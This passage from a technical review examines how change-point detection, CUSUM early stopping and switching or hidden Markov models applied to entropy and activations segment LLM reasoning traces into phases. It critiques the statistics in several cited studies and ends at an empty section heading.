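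This artificial step fades, whereas the curves of Xu and colleagues stay low until the end, so alignment alone can't explain their result. Alignment combined with a gradual decline could, because if entropy fluctuated while falling slowly throughout every trace, the aligned average would start high, end low and still drop sharply in the middle. The average curve is therefore good evidence that models become more certain, but only weak evidence that the change is abrupt. A fair test would apply the same alignment to simulated series with a gradual decline and the same correlation between neighbouring values.

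Xu and colleagues also report that the entropy distributions of the two regions differ, with Kullback–Leibler divergences between 0.87 and 1.31. This shows that there is a change for CUSUM to detect, but not whether the change is abrupt, because early and late values would also differ if entropy declined slowly.

Individual traces avoid the problem of averaging. Xu and colleagues plot six, and each has a high plateau, a sharp fall and a low plateau. Six examples can't show how common the pattern is, but there is also a count for the DeepSeek model on AIME 2025. It uses the sign of CUSUM's log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when a value fits the confidence region better:

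| Pattern | Share of traces | Accuracy with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio stays positive once it has become positive | 36% | 74.6% |
| The ratio becomes negative again at least once | 63% | 55.6% |
| The ratio is never positive | 1% | 0% |

The 36% and 63% shares don't measure how many traces have one abrupt change. The 36% includes traces that are confident from the first step and so contain no drop, while a trace with a single real change can easily fall in the 63%. In the earlier CUSUM example, 13% of values after the change have a negative ratio, so only about 1.5% of traces with 30 later steps would have no negative ratios. The accuracies together imply an overall accuracy of 61.9%, but the main results give 41.0% for the same model on the same problems, so the count may describe a different set of traces.

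The rise in accuracy is stronger evidence, because the alignment used only entropy, not whether the answers were correct. If the steepest falls in entropy were just random fluctuations, we wouldn't expect accuracy to jump at the same place. The falls do seem to mark a real change in many traces, although accuracy keeps rising for about 20 more steps.

### How much does stopping early save?

If a model's answer is already settled, the rest of the trace may be unnecessary. Xu and colleagues ran CUSUM on answer entropy and stopped the model at the first alarm. They tested this on AIME problems from two years and graduate-level science questions.

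| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, early exit | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 45.02% | 44.44% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.32% | 73.30% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 73.69% | 71.45% | 11.1% |
| Mean | 64.34% | 63.06% | 10.1% |

In the paper's main result, stopping early lowers average accuracy by 1.28 percentage points, from 64.34% with full reasoning to 63.06%, although the paper describes the method as working "without compromising accuracy". The paper also reports using 11.1% fewer tokens, but its average token counts fall from 13,814 to 12,413, a reduction of 10.1%.

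CUSUM did better than two simpler rules. DEER, which stops at the first sufficiently confident answer, reached 59.78% and saved 9.1% of tokens. Dynasor, which stops when the model keeps giving the same answer, reached 58.70% and saved 8.7%. The gap was widest in traces whose log-likelihood ratio became negative again, where DEER lost 14.6 points compared with full reasoning, Dynasor lost 8.7 and CUSUM lost 1.5. The worked series would suggest this advantage, since a brief dip is enough to trigger a simple cut-off but not CUSUM.

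Savings of 10% are small if models write up to two thirds of a trace after the drop. Much of the gap between the savings and the text written after the drop comes from the alarm thresholds, which are 35 for the DeepSeek model, 125 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 65 for the larger one. Dividing each threshold by the model's divergence gives expected alarm delays of about 40, 95 and 64 steps, or roughly 5,100, 12,200 and 8,200 tokens.

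The DeepSeek model's correct traces on AIME 2025 average 7,516 tokens. If the drop came 34% of the way through such a trace, at about 2,500 tokens, the alarm would not be due until about 7,700 tokens, after the model had finished. Most of the savings must therefore come from longer traces. Xu and colleagues chose high thresholds to give answers time to improve after the drop.

With thresholds this high, the theoretical guarantee against false alarms means little in practice. With a threshold of 35, the guaranteed average is at least $e^{35}$ steps before a false alarm, or over a million billion. Yet on AIME 2025, early stopping turned 4.3% of the DeepSeek model's correct answers into wrong ones. In these traces, the model had probably been confident of a wrong answer for a long stretch and would later have corrected it. Under CUSUM's theory, such alarms aren't false, because the entropy had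 in fact dropped.

Models also settle on wrong answers and never correct them. The DeepSeek traces that settled on a wrong answer averaged 19,210 tokens. CUSUM shortened these traces by 20.4% and those that settled on the right answer by 13.0%. Xu and colleagues conclude that CUSUM detects convergence whether or not the answer is correct. The model solved only 41% of these problems and almost every trace converged, so more than half of the drops led to a wrong answer.

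The final CUSUM score carries some information about correctness. When Xu and colleagues used it to weight votes among 64 traces per problem, the smaller Qwen3 model scored 3.33 points higher on AIME 2025 than with an equal vote. However, the score grows with every confident step, so it favours traces that continue long after settling as well as traces that settle firmly.

The text attributes the running times quoted earlier, 504 seconds without early stopping and 419 seconds with it, to the smaller Qwen3 model. This needs correcting, because the accuracies and token counts beside them are exactly those of the DeepSeek model on AIME 2025. On these problems, early stopping cut the DeepSeek model's token use by 19.3% and the Qwen3 model's by only 8.6%. If probing added the same 3% to the time per token, early stopping would cut the Qwen3 model's running time by about 6%, not 17%.

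### An earlier search for change points

In December 2024, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues) applied Bayesian change-point detection to step-by-step answers from GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues later described their work as the first to monitor chain-of-thought reasoning with classical change-point methods. Because the earlier paper analysed finished responses, their claim could be true of detection during generation, but not of change-point analysis of reasoning in general.

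Their method measures where a response is heading by generating many alternative endings:

1. GPT-3.5 writes one response to a question, always choosing the most likely token.
2. At each position, the researchers take up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5%, and let the model complete the response 30 times from each.
3. A second language model extracts the final answers. Weighted by their probabilities, these give a distribution over answers at every position.
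4. The researchers calculate how far each distribution is from the one at the start. They then fit a series of straight lines to these distances, with a change point wherever one line gives way to another.

This takes about a million tokens, or $2, per response, so Bigelow and colleagues used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks, which cost about $500 in total. They later found that 10 to 20 completions per token gave similar numbers of change points, which would cut the cost by up to two thirds.

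| Task | Responses with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that require combining several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% |
| School mathematics | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |

On average, only 29% of responses have a change point. In most of the others, the model favours one answer throughout. Many of these questions are easy, so GPT-3.5 may often be certain of its answer before it writes the first step. A reasoning model has more to work out on competition problems, which could explain why almost all of Xu and colleagues' traces reach a confident state only later.

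The percentages are rough because there were only 30 questions. A figure of 63%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 78%. The software also rescales every series, which can make tiny fluctuations in a flat series look like real changes. To counter this, Bigelow and colleagues added a little noise and adjusted a setting by hand, so the percentages depend partly on that adjustment.

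The examples show more clearly what a change point marks. One question asks for an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer is Robin Tunney, which is correct. Then the model writes "Mia Sara", an actress born on June 19, 1967, and nearly all continuations give her as the answer. In a physics problem, the change comes when the model writes the first digit of its result, where "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. In a problem about electricity costs, an opening bracket shifts the most likely answer from $504 to $3,528, neither of which is the correct answer, 21.

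These changes happen in the middle of recalling a fact, stating a result or adding a remark, and none falls between planning and computing. In the task that uses the last letters of names, many come only when the model writes out its final answer.

Bigelow and colleagues also tested whether unlikely tokens could explain the change points. They found only a very slight positive correlation between the probability of a change point and the probability of the token at that position. Some of the clearest change points were at tokens the model was very likely to write. Cutting a trace wherever the model writes an unlikely token, as *AdaptiveStep* does, would therefore miss many of the changes in the answer that the study found by resampling.

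### Changes in the first 64 tokens

Change-point detection on token entropy itself has given weaker results. In *When Should LLMs Reason?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict from the start of a response whether a question needs step-by-step reasoning. An earlier version was titled *When Do LLMs Reason? A Dynamical Systems View via Entropy Phase Transitions*, but the current one treats the shift between regimes only as an analogy.

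They recorded the entropy of the first 64 tokens for about 23,000 questions per model. They used the total entropy, its trend and its variability to sort the questions into those to answer directly, those that need an ordinary response and those that need step-by-step reasoning. On four models, they then searched each entropy series for changes using CUSUM, which reported a change only if it passed a threshold, and binary segmentation, which always returned the best single split.

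| Group | Series in which CUSUM found a change | Median position of the best split |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19–30% | token 33–38 |
| Ordinary response | 7–19% | token 15–38 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25–42% | token 9–28 |

In every group, CUSUM found no change in most series. Xia and colleagues set its threshold at the level that only 5% of shuffled series would exceed. Shuffling removes any correlation between neighbouring tokens as well as any change, so a correlated series without a change could exceed the threshold more than 5% of the time. The lowest detection rates, around 7% to 9%, are therefore little evidence of change.

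Xia and colleagues report, as evidence for a transition, that the best split explained 2.3 to 4.0 times as much variance as random splits. But the best split will almost always explain more variance than a random one, even in a series with no transition. The ratio would be 2.6 for a noiseless series with a single step in the middle, and around four or five for 64 independent random values with no step. We therefore can't tell from the reported ratios whether there was a real transition or only noise.

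The early splits in the step-by-step reasoning group look more interesting, because the best split in a series without a change would have a median position near the middle, at about token 32. However, the researchers formed the groups using the trend of the same 64 values, so some difference between the groups was to be expected. They acknowledge this and say the analysis doesn't independently establish a transition in reasoning quality.

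Even a convincing change point within 64 tokens would reveal little about phases. At 20 tokens per sentence, that is about three sentences, enough for an opening plan but rarely for a calculation and a check. Most of the models also weren't trained specifically for long reasoning.

### "Wait" before and after the jump

If change points separate phases, the text on either side should differ in function. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, provide some evidence by studying where models write "wait". They cut traces off at many points, asked for an answer, and calculated the probability of the correct answer. This probability often jumped instead of rising gradually.

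They placed the jump where the average probability increased most from the four measurements before a position to the four after it. Every trace has a largest increase, so this method would find a "jump" even in a trace whose probability rose smoothly. It also requires knowing the correct answer, which a monitor normally doesn't know. Still, it gives a useful reference point for comparing the words before and after.

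Hwang and colleagues call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A typical rethink begins "Wait, but in this case", and a typical recall begins "Wait, but let me double-check". They assigned these names by position alone, without judging what each sentence does, so the same sentence could count as a rethink in one trace and a recall in another.

One study compared two 32-billion-parameter models built from the same base model, the first trained on about 800,000 reasoning examples and the second on only about 1,000. The second model wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but a rethink in the first model was about four times as likely to come before a rise of more than 80 percentage points within the next 384 tokens. The two models had similar numbers of recalls. So a model can write "wait" often without making much progress towards an answer.

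"Wait" is also more common in traces that end in a wrong answer. In the model with more training examples, its average probability at the start of a paragraph was 25.8% in these traces and 15.4% in those with a right answer. Hwang and colleagues suppressed "wait" together with other words typical of wrong traces, such as "alternatively" and "but". This lowered that model's average accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3%, but raised that of the model with few training examples from 70.2% to 71.2%. These words may help some models, but the experiment can't show that a "wait" causes the jump that follows it.

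The most relevant result for phases is that "wait" appears on both sides of the jump. Models question and check their work both before and after they find the answer. A change point at the jump would separate these similar sentences, and the segment before it would also contain planning and computing.

### Commitment to an answer

These points mark changes in how strongly the model favors one answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* defines a trace as committed from the earliest point after which one answer keeps at least 80% of the probability until the end. If there is no such point, the trace is never committed.

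The study estimated commitment times for 16 open models on four benchmarks by completing the reasoning 16 times from every sixteenth token. On a scale from 0 at the start of a trace to 1 at the end, commitment times for the same model and benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.29 if they were spread evenly over the whole trace. An average such as the 30% that Xu and colleagues report for easy problems is therefore a poor predictor of where a single trace will settle.

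Answer entropy also doesn't show which answer the model gives the highest probability. If the model goes from 90% on 12 to 90% on 18, the entropy is the same before and after. If this switch happens within the 128 tokens between two measurements, CUSUM can't detect it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* found that traces for the same question could have very similar entropy curves but different leading answers.

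The result can also depend on how researchers get the model's answer. Xu and colleagues force an answer immediately, while Bigelow and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning first. In the invented trace, a forced answer after sentence 3 would almost certainly be the mistaken 53. But if the model usually catches the mistake when it checks its work, most continuations from that point would end with the correct answer, 41. The first method would then find a commitment to 53, while the second would find an early commitment to 41.

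Neither would find the boundary between planning and computing. In the invented trace, that boundary comes after sentence 1, when the model has no answer yet. Forced-answer entropy would fall at sentence 3, during a computing phase, and rise at sentence 6. A detector for rises might therefore find some backtracking, but the CUSUM of Xu and colleagues detects only falls. Even a detector for rises would miss most checks, because 84% to 89% of the traces that Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues studied contained only one distinct answer.

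The studies here didn't compare their change points with phase labels. Measuring every 128 tokens would also be too coarse to detect most phases, since the median segment in *Routes of Reasoning* is one-eighth that length. The timing of the drops also suggests that they mark commitment to an answer. Xu and colleagues found them at 30% to 56% of the trace, later than the typical first answers in *Routes of Reasoning*, at 8% to 21%. If their models follow the same pattern, the drop comes during the repeated checks after a first answer, when further checking rarely changes that answer.

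## What do hidden Markov and related models recover?

A hidden Markov model can return to an earlier state, so it should suit traces that go through several rounds of checking. But nobody seems to have fitted one to the confidence or entropy of a reasoning trace and scored its states against phase labels. The main studies of latent states in reasoning use activations instead. *ARES* uses entropy, but it assumes its two states rather than estimating them from data.

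*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (2024) is the closest work that uses confidence. The observed value is a model's confidence in a statement, and the latent variable is whether the statement is true. The method estimates the distribution of confidence separately for statements labelled true and false, so the labels define what each state means. The same could be done with the entropies of sentences labelled as planning or computing. In the paper, a confidence of 0.95 has an emission probability of 0.65 even when the statement is false, so a high score can be weak evidence of truth.

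Two other studies fit hidden Markov models to data from language models, but neither uses them to find reasoning phases. *PoLLMgraph* (2024) fits one to simplified activations, then counts how often each latent state occurs in text with and without hallucinations. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) fits one to a model's successes and failures over successive interactions. It chooses the number of states by how well they predict later outcomes, which gives three for Claude on reasoning tasks and one on coding. The paper warns that this number balances prediction against complexity and is not the true number of states.

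### Vowels, consonants and three different claims

*A Comparison of Word2Vec, HMM2Vec, and PCA2Vec for Malware Classification* (2021) describes a classic example of a successful result, in which a two-state hidden Markov model was trained on English text with 27 symbols and no information about the language. Over 100 rounds of training, the log-likelihood rose from −165,097 to −137,305. One state produced the vowels and the other the consonants.

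This result supports three separate claims. The higher likelihood shows that the model predicts the text better, which it could do even if its states meant nothing to a reader. The states are also interpretable, because a reader can recognise the vowels from the emission probabilities. Finally, the states match the division of letters into vowels and consonants, which was established independently of the model, and this agreement can be counted.

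The same source reports that earlier researchers found sensible interpretations for models with up to 12 states. Nobody had a list of 12 letter classes in advance, so those results show that people can interpret the states, but not that the states match known labels. Letters are also easier to classify than entropy values, because an "e" is always a vowel, whereas an entropy of 0.3 can occur in any phase.

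### From activations to states

Three studies of reasoning follow activations along a trace and divide them into states. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded the final-layer activations at the end of each sentence for eight models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B. They reduced each set of activations to 40 numbers, which kept about half the variance. They then fitted one linear rule to predict each sentence's activations from the previous sentence's. The errors fell into clusters, four according to BIC and a similar criterion, and these four regimes became the states of a switching linear model.

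Their data contain about 9,800 traces and 40,000 transitions between sentences, or about four transitions per trace. The average trace therefore has about five sentences, which leaves little room for planning, computing, checking and backtracking. The language models also predate the current kind of reasoning training.

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues did use reasoning models. For *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, they compared four base models, of 1.5, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with versions trained for reasoning. The models answered questions from GSM8K and SVAMP (two sets of school problems), MATH-500 (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects). The analysis has four steps:

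1. Take the activations at the last token of each sentence, from one layer of the model.
2. Train a small network to turn them into a shorter vector, or embedding, so that neighbouring sentences of a trace lie close together while distant sentences and other problems lie far apart.
3. Fit switching linear models with different numbers of states to the embeddings, and choose the number by BIC.
4. Give each sentence its most probable state, based on the complete trace.

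Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, work with tokens instead of sentences. They train a network to compress all middle-layer activations up to the current token into a summary of 128 numbers, chosen so that each summary predicts the next. For a 20-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, they sort the summaries into 64 clusters and merge these into 12 groups. Each token goes to the nearest cluster regardless of where the previous token went, so this isn't a hidden Markov model, and any long runs of tokens in one cluster must come from the summaries themselves.

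The three studies provide different evidence for each claim:

| Study | Do the states predict what comes next? | Can a reader interpret them? | Do they match independent labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson and Reisizadeh | yes, the next activations | the researchers suggest names | not tested for phases |
| Harrasse and colleagues | yes, by a small margin | yes, through the labelled stages | partly, on one benchmark |
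| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | yes, but only the next summary | yes, in examples and model ratings | not tested |

### How well do the states predict the next step?

Researchers usually measure prediction by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the next value that the model explains. Carson and Reisizadeh removed parts of their model one at a time and found that the full version, with four regimes, reached 0.74, while a version with only one regime reached 0.58. Using four regimes instead of one therefore explains a substantial 16 percentage points more of the variance.

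The gain doesn't show what separates the regimes. Clusters in the errors could reflect phases, but they could also reflect sentence length, question type or the model that wrote the sentence. The paper doesn't report how the four regimes are distributed across models and benchmarks, which would be a simple check.

Switching between states adds much less in the study by Harrasse and colleagues. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it raised $R^2$ over a single linear rule by 0.04 to 0.06 for three reasoning models. The gain was larger for the base model in all six comparisons, at 0.06 to 0.12. This is in some tension with the paper's conclusion that reasoning training produces a richer organisation of states, although the reasoning models may gain less because a single rule already describes them better.

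Two controls test whether the states are real. In one, the label swap, the researchers kept the fitted rules but swapped the states they applied to. Prediction became much worse for every model and benchmark, so the researchers concluded that the states aren't spurious clusters.

But a swap would also worsen predictions from spurious clusters. If we split values from a single normal distribution at the mean and predict each value by the average of its half, the $R^2$ is 0.64. Exchanging the two averages lowers it to −1.91. Any division fitted to the data will predict worse when its labels are exchanged, so the drop is weak evidence of real states unless it is compared with the drop for data without states.

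The sentence shuffle is more informative. The researchers shuffled the sentences within each trace, kept their embeddings, and refitted the switching model. The table shows the results for the reasoning models.

| Model and benchmark | Mean run in sentences, real order | Mean run, shuffled | Gain in R², real order | Gain in R², shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 6.12 | 2.14 | +0.049 | −0.250 |
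| Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 7.98 | 3.04 | +0.061 | −0.349 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 7.82 | 3.05 | +0.039 | −0.166 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 6.05 | 2.59 | +0.035 | −0.229 |
| Qwen 14B, MATH-500 | 3.45 | 1.84 | +0.064 | −0.220 |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 6.79 | 2.14 | +0.042 | −0.233 |

Shuffling shortens the runs by about half or more and turns every gain into a loss. If the states only reflected the type of each sentence, sentence order shouldn't matter this much for prediction.

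However, gradual drift would produce the same contrast. Suppose the embedding moves steadily in one direction over a trace of 50 sentences. Five states would divide the trace into five runs of ten sentences each, and after shuffling the average run would be about 1.25 sentences. The states would mark only how far into the trace each sentence falls. The shuffle therefore shows that order matters, but not that the trace consists of distinct phases.

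Training the embedding could also create long runs, because it pulls neighbouring sentences together. Harrasse and colleagues checked this by training with random non-neighbouring sentences from the same trace instead. The reasoning models still stayed in their states longer than the base models in all 12 tested combinations of model and benchmark. Removing a statistical prior meant to encourage persistence also changed almost nothing, but this check is weak because, by the paper's formula, the prior adds the same amount to every transition and so doesn't favour staying in the same state.

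Ustaomeroglu and Qu report much higher values. Their summaries predict the next summary with an $R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.98, across two models and two sets of text. The best alternative, such as the raw activations or a simple compression of them, reaches 0.57 to 0.79. But each representation is predicting its own next value, so one that changes slowly will score high. Even a moving average over 50 independent random values has an $R^2$ of 0.96, because consecutive averages share 49 of their 50 values.

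Slowness can't be the whole explanation, since a method trained to change slowly from token to token scored only 0.45 to 0.71. A long moving average of the activations would have been a more demanding comparison. The researchers did compare their summaries with a four-token average, but in a different test, on text with planted scene changes. In that test, the average blurred the boundaries, while the learned summaries changed sharply.

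### The number and length of states

For each model, Harrasse and colleagues report the number of states and the persistence, which is the share of neighbouring sentence pairs with the same state. The mean run in the table is calculated from the persistence $p$ as $1/(1-p)$. The last two columns concern a measure of how far the transition probabilities are from uniform random switching.

| Model | States | Persistence | Mean run in sentences | Distance from random switching | Persistence minus 1/states |
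|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 5.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 4.3 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 3.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
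| QwQ 32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 4.8 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The reasoning models have 4.7 to 5.8 states on average, each lasting about four to six sentences. Reasoning training clearly raised persistence for the Llama model but barely changed it for the two smaller Qwen models. The paper acknowledges this variation and gives most weight to the distance from random switching, because it rose in all four pairs. It interprets the rise as a more differentiated pattern of transitions.

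The last column suggests a simpler explanation. For $K$ states, random switching gives every transition a probability of $1/K$. If staying is the only transition more likely than that, the distance is exactly

$$p - \frac{1}{K}$$

whatever the order of the other states. This formula reproduces all eight published values to within 0.02. The distance therefore combines persistence and the number of states, and contains almost no information about which state follows which. If one state regularly followed another, as computing follows planning, that would be good evidence for phases, but this measure would hardly reflect it.

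Persistence also depends on the number of states. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model with more states than necessary can split one of them into interchangeable copies and fit the data equally well. Suppose a state continues with a probability of 0.9 and so lasts 10 sentences on average. If the model splits it into two copies and chooses between them at random at each step, each copy continues with a probability of only 0.45 and lasts about 1.8 sentences on average. The simulations by Pohle and colleagues showed that BIC doesn't reliably prevent such extra states.

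The lengths in the table cause a problem for backtracking, which in *ReasonOps* almost always lasts for a single span. A hidden Markov model tends to smooth away such short visits, as it did with the dip in the worked series. Assume five states, a persistence of 0.79, and equal chances of moving to each of the other four states, or 0.0525 each. To label one sentence as backtracking in the middle of a long computation, the model has to accept two switches in place of two stays. The observed value must then favour backtracking by a factor of

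$$\left(\frac{0.79}{0.0525}\right)^2 \approx 226$$

The activations from one sentence could provide that much evidence because they contain many numbers, but the sentence's average entropy alone is unlikely to. If two phases have normally distributed entropies with the same spread, their means would need to be about 3.3 standard deviations apart for a typical sentence to reach this factor. A more realistic difference of a third of a standard deviation would give a typical factor of only 1.06.

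Short backtracking would be easier to detect if the model learned that backtracking is brief. Suppose computing continues with probability 0.8 and leads to backtracking with probability 0.05, and backtracking always returns to computing after one sentence. The required factor is then only about 13, and the means would need to be 2.3 standard deviations apart. But to learn this, the model must first find a separate backtracking state, and it tends to miss the short visits that define that state.

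The average persistence of 0.79 doesn't rule out such a state. At that level, about a fifth of all runs should last only one sentence, and runs in some states may be much shorter than in others. Harrasse and colleagues didn't test whether their method finds one-sentence backtracks.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's clustering has the opposite problem, because nothing in it discourages switching. For five of their 12 groups, they report mean runs of 2.9 to 4.7 tokens. These figures may refer to the finer clusters within each group, in which case runs of the groups themselves are longer. Either way, many of the runs are much shorter than a sentence. The method can catch a brief "Wait", but it can also split an ordinary sentence into several pieces.

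### What readers see in the states

Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that their four regimes could represent breaking a problem down, putting an answer together, exploring, and getting stuck in a loop. The paper doesn't show how often the sentences in each regime fit its name, and someone who saw the same clusters without the names might choose different ones.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu had GPT-5.4 name their groups from example passages. Several names resemble phases. "Symbolic transformation" is close to computing, and "explicit enumeration and verification" is close to checking. In one trace, exploratory search interrupts a long stretch of symbolic transformation three times, once at "Wait, we already added 6". The trace was the first random sample from the test set, so the researchers didn't pick it for its clarity.

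They applied the same clustering to raw activations and to compressed versions of them. The resulting groups changed every few tokens and mostly followed individual words. This suggests that clustering the values at each token isn't enough to segment a token-level series, even with thousands of numbers per token. However, the researchers judged the groups mainly by looking at a few traces.

They also compared descriptions of 100 traces. One language model described each trace from its text, and another described it from the sequence of groups alone, with one group for every 50 tokens. Other language models rated how similar the two descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. The learned summaries scored 5.74, while two methods that break activations down into many separate features scored 4.86 and 3.52.

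A score of 5.74 is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative description would get. Most solutions to mathematics problems begin by setting up the problem, continue with calculations and end with an answer. A description of a typical solution might therefore earn a fair rating for almost any trace. Giving the second model the groups from a different trace would measure this. Windows of 50 tokens are also longer than most planning and backtracking, so the score provides no evidence about short phases.

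### Does changing a state change the reasoning?

Interventions can test an interpretation better than reading examples can. If a state represents the use of a known formula, pushing the model towards that state should make it use a formula. Ustaomeroglu and Qu asked a model to add the numbers from 1 to 11, which it normally did one at a time. When they pushed its activations towards a cluster named "known formula retrieval", it used $n(n+1)/2$ instead. For the numbers from 1 to 61, the model used the formula without being pushed, and no push made it add them one by one.

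They repeated this more systematically with a cluster for resolving ambiguity. The expected behaviour appeared for 30 of 33 new prompts, compared with 20 of 33 for a competing method that they had tuned more. This is good evidence that the cluster is related to resolving ambiguity. But a segmentation also needs the model to be in that cluster whenever it resolves an ambiguity, and this result doesn't show that.

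Harrasse and colleagues steered base models towards the state transitions of their reasoning versions and tested them on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. The steered models solved 22% to 60% of these problems at least once in eight new attempts, against the paper's baseline of 0% for the unsteered model.

But 0% is the wrong baseline, because the researchers chose problems that the model had failed eight times in a row. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts without steering. Part of the improvement may therefore be luck, and the researchers could measure how much by running eight new attempts without steering.

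The same study used the states to choose between unfinished traces, giving lower scores to those that had spent more time in states associated with wrong answers. Compared with a vote among complete traces, this improved accuracy in 11 of 12 settings, and by 4.5 percentage points on average across all 12. The score also includes other measures of quality, so the result doesn't isolate the contribution of the states. A state can also be associated with wrong answers without corresponding to any phase.

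### Agreement with labelled stages

The strongest evidence that latent states match phases also comes from Harrasse and colleagues. They defined a list of reasoning stages by hand and had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, label every sentence with one. For three reasoning models on GSM8K, they then calculated how each stage's sentences were distributed over the latent states.

| Labelled stage | Result |
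|---|---|
| expressing uncertainty, checking | together in one state for two models, in separate states for the third |
| giving the final answer | mostly in one state for all three models |
| computing | concentrated in one state of the 14-billion-parameter model, together with recalling facts |
| planning, setting up the problem | spread over several states |

The latent states match the text labels most clearly in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where one state contains 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that check earlier work. The labelling model was given only the text, and the states were inferred only from activations, so the labelling can't have produced this match. The match suggests that activations differ when a model expresses uncertainty or checks its work.

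These percentages measure recall but not precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences check earlier work, and 68 of those checks are in one state. If the state has 200 sentences, 34% of them are checks, and only 20 checks would be expected there by chance. If it has 600 sentences, 11% are checks and 60 would be expected by chance, so the match would be barely better than random. The paper doesn't report a score that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa.

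The labels are also uncertain, because the paper doesn't compare them with human labels and the labelling model is much smaller than those used in the Schoenfeld-based studies. GSM8K problems also rarely require a change of strategy. The paper doesn't discuss backtracking as a stage, although some of it may fall under the uncertainty stage.

Of the four phases, checking has some support, computing has support in one model, and planning has none. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a simple account of entropy, in which uncertain planning alternates with confident computing.

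Carson and Reisizadeh did compare their method with an independent measure, but of belief instead of phase. They led two models through about 3,000 traces of roughly 50 sentences, and inserted misinformation into some of them. At each step they asked whether the false claim was true, and computed

$$\text{belief} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

Most traces stayed near 0 or moved sharply towards 1. A switching model with three regimes (factual, undecided and misinformed) predicted which side a language model would end on with 88% accuracy for one language model and 85% for the other. A recurrent neural network reached 68% and 65%.

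The belief score is computed from the probabilities of a forced answer, so it is closely related to answer entropy, and its sharp moves resemble the shift from an unsettled to a settled answer. But the switching model used activations, not the score. The experiment therefore shows that activations can predict such a shift. It did not test whether a hidden Markov model could follow the shift from the score alone.

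A confidence series contains less information than the input to any of these models. Token entropy is calculated from the final-layer activations, so at any one token it can't add information about the phase beyond what they contain. Averaging entropy over a sentence adds information from other tokens, which the sentence-level studies left out by using only the last token of each sentence. That might help identify planning, if uncertainty in the middle of a sentence distinguishes it from other phases. Testing this would require fitting the same models to sentence entropies and scoring them against the same labels.

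## Do the segments hold when the model, settings or task change?

A saved reasoning trace can be run through the model again to record the probabilities at each position without generating new text. Because the text is the same, its phases can't have changed. But a different temperature, a compressed copy of the model or a later stage of its training would give different entropies, so a segmentation algorithm might put its boundaries elsewhere.

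### Temperature and truncated sampling

If three tokens at a position have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The probabilities become 0.970, 0.015 and 0.015, and the entropy falls from 0.64 nats to 0.16.

If every position lost the same proportion of its entropy, a monitor could lower its threshold to match. But the loss depends on the shape of the distribution:

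| Probabilities at a temperature of 1 | Entropy at 1 | Entropy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8, and 0.01 for each of twenty other tokens | 1.10 | 0.03 |

The position in the bottom row has the highest entropy of the three at a temperature of 1 and the lowest at 0.5. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues used an entropy threshold of 0.672 to pick out forking tokens. That threshold selects the lower two rows at a temperature of 1 but only the middle row at 0.5. It is safer to compute entropy from the raw scores at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the model samples at. The sampling temperature then affects the entropy series only through the tokens the model draws.

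Truncated sampling has a similar effect. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set level, such as 0.95, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. In the bottom row, this removes five of the twenty unlikely tokens and lowers the entropy at a temperature of 1 from 1.10 to 0.86. Anyone setting up a monitor therefore needs to know whether the software records probabilities before or after truncation.

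### Incomplete probabilities and missing text

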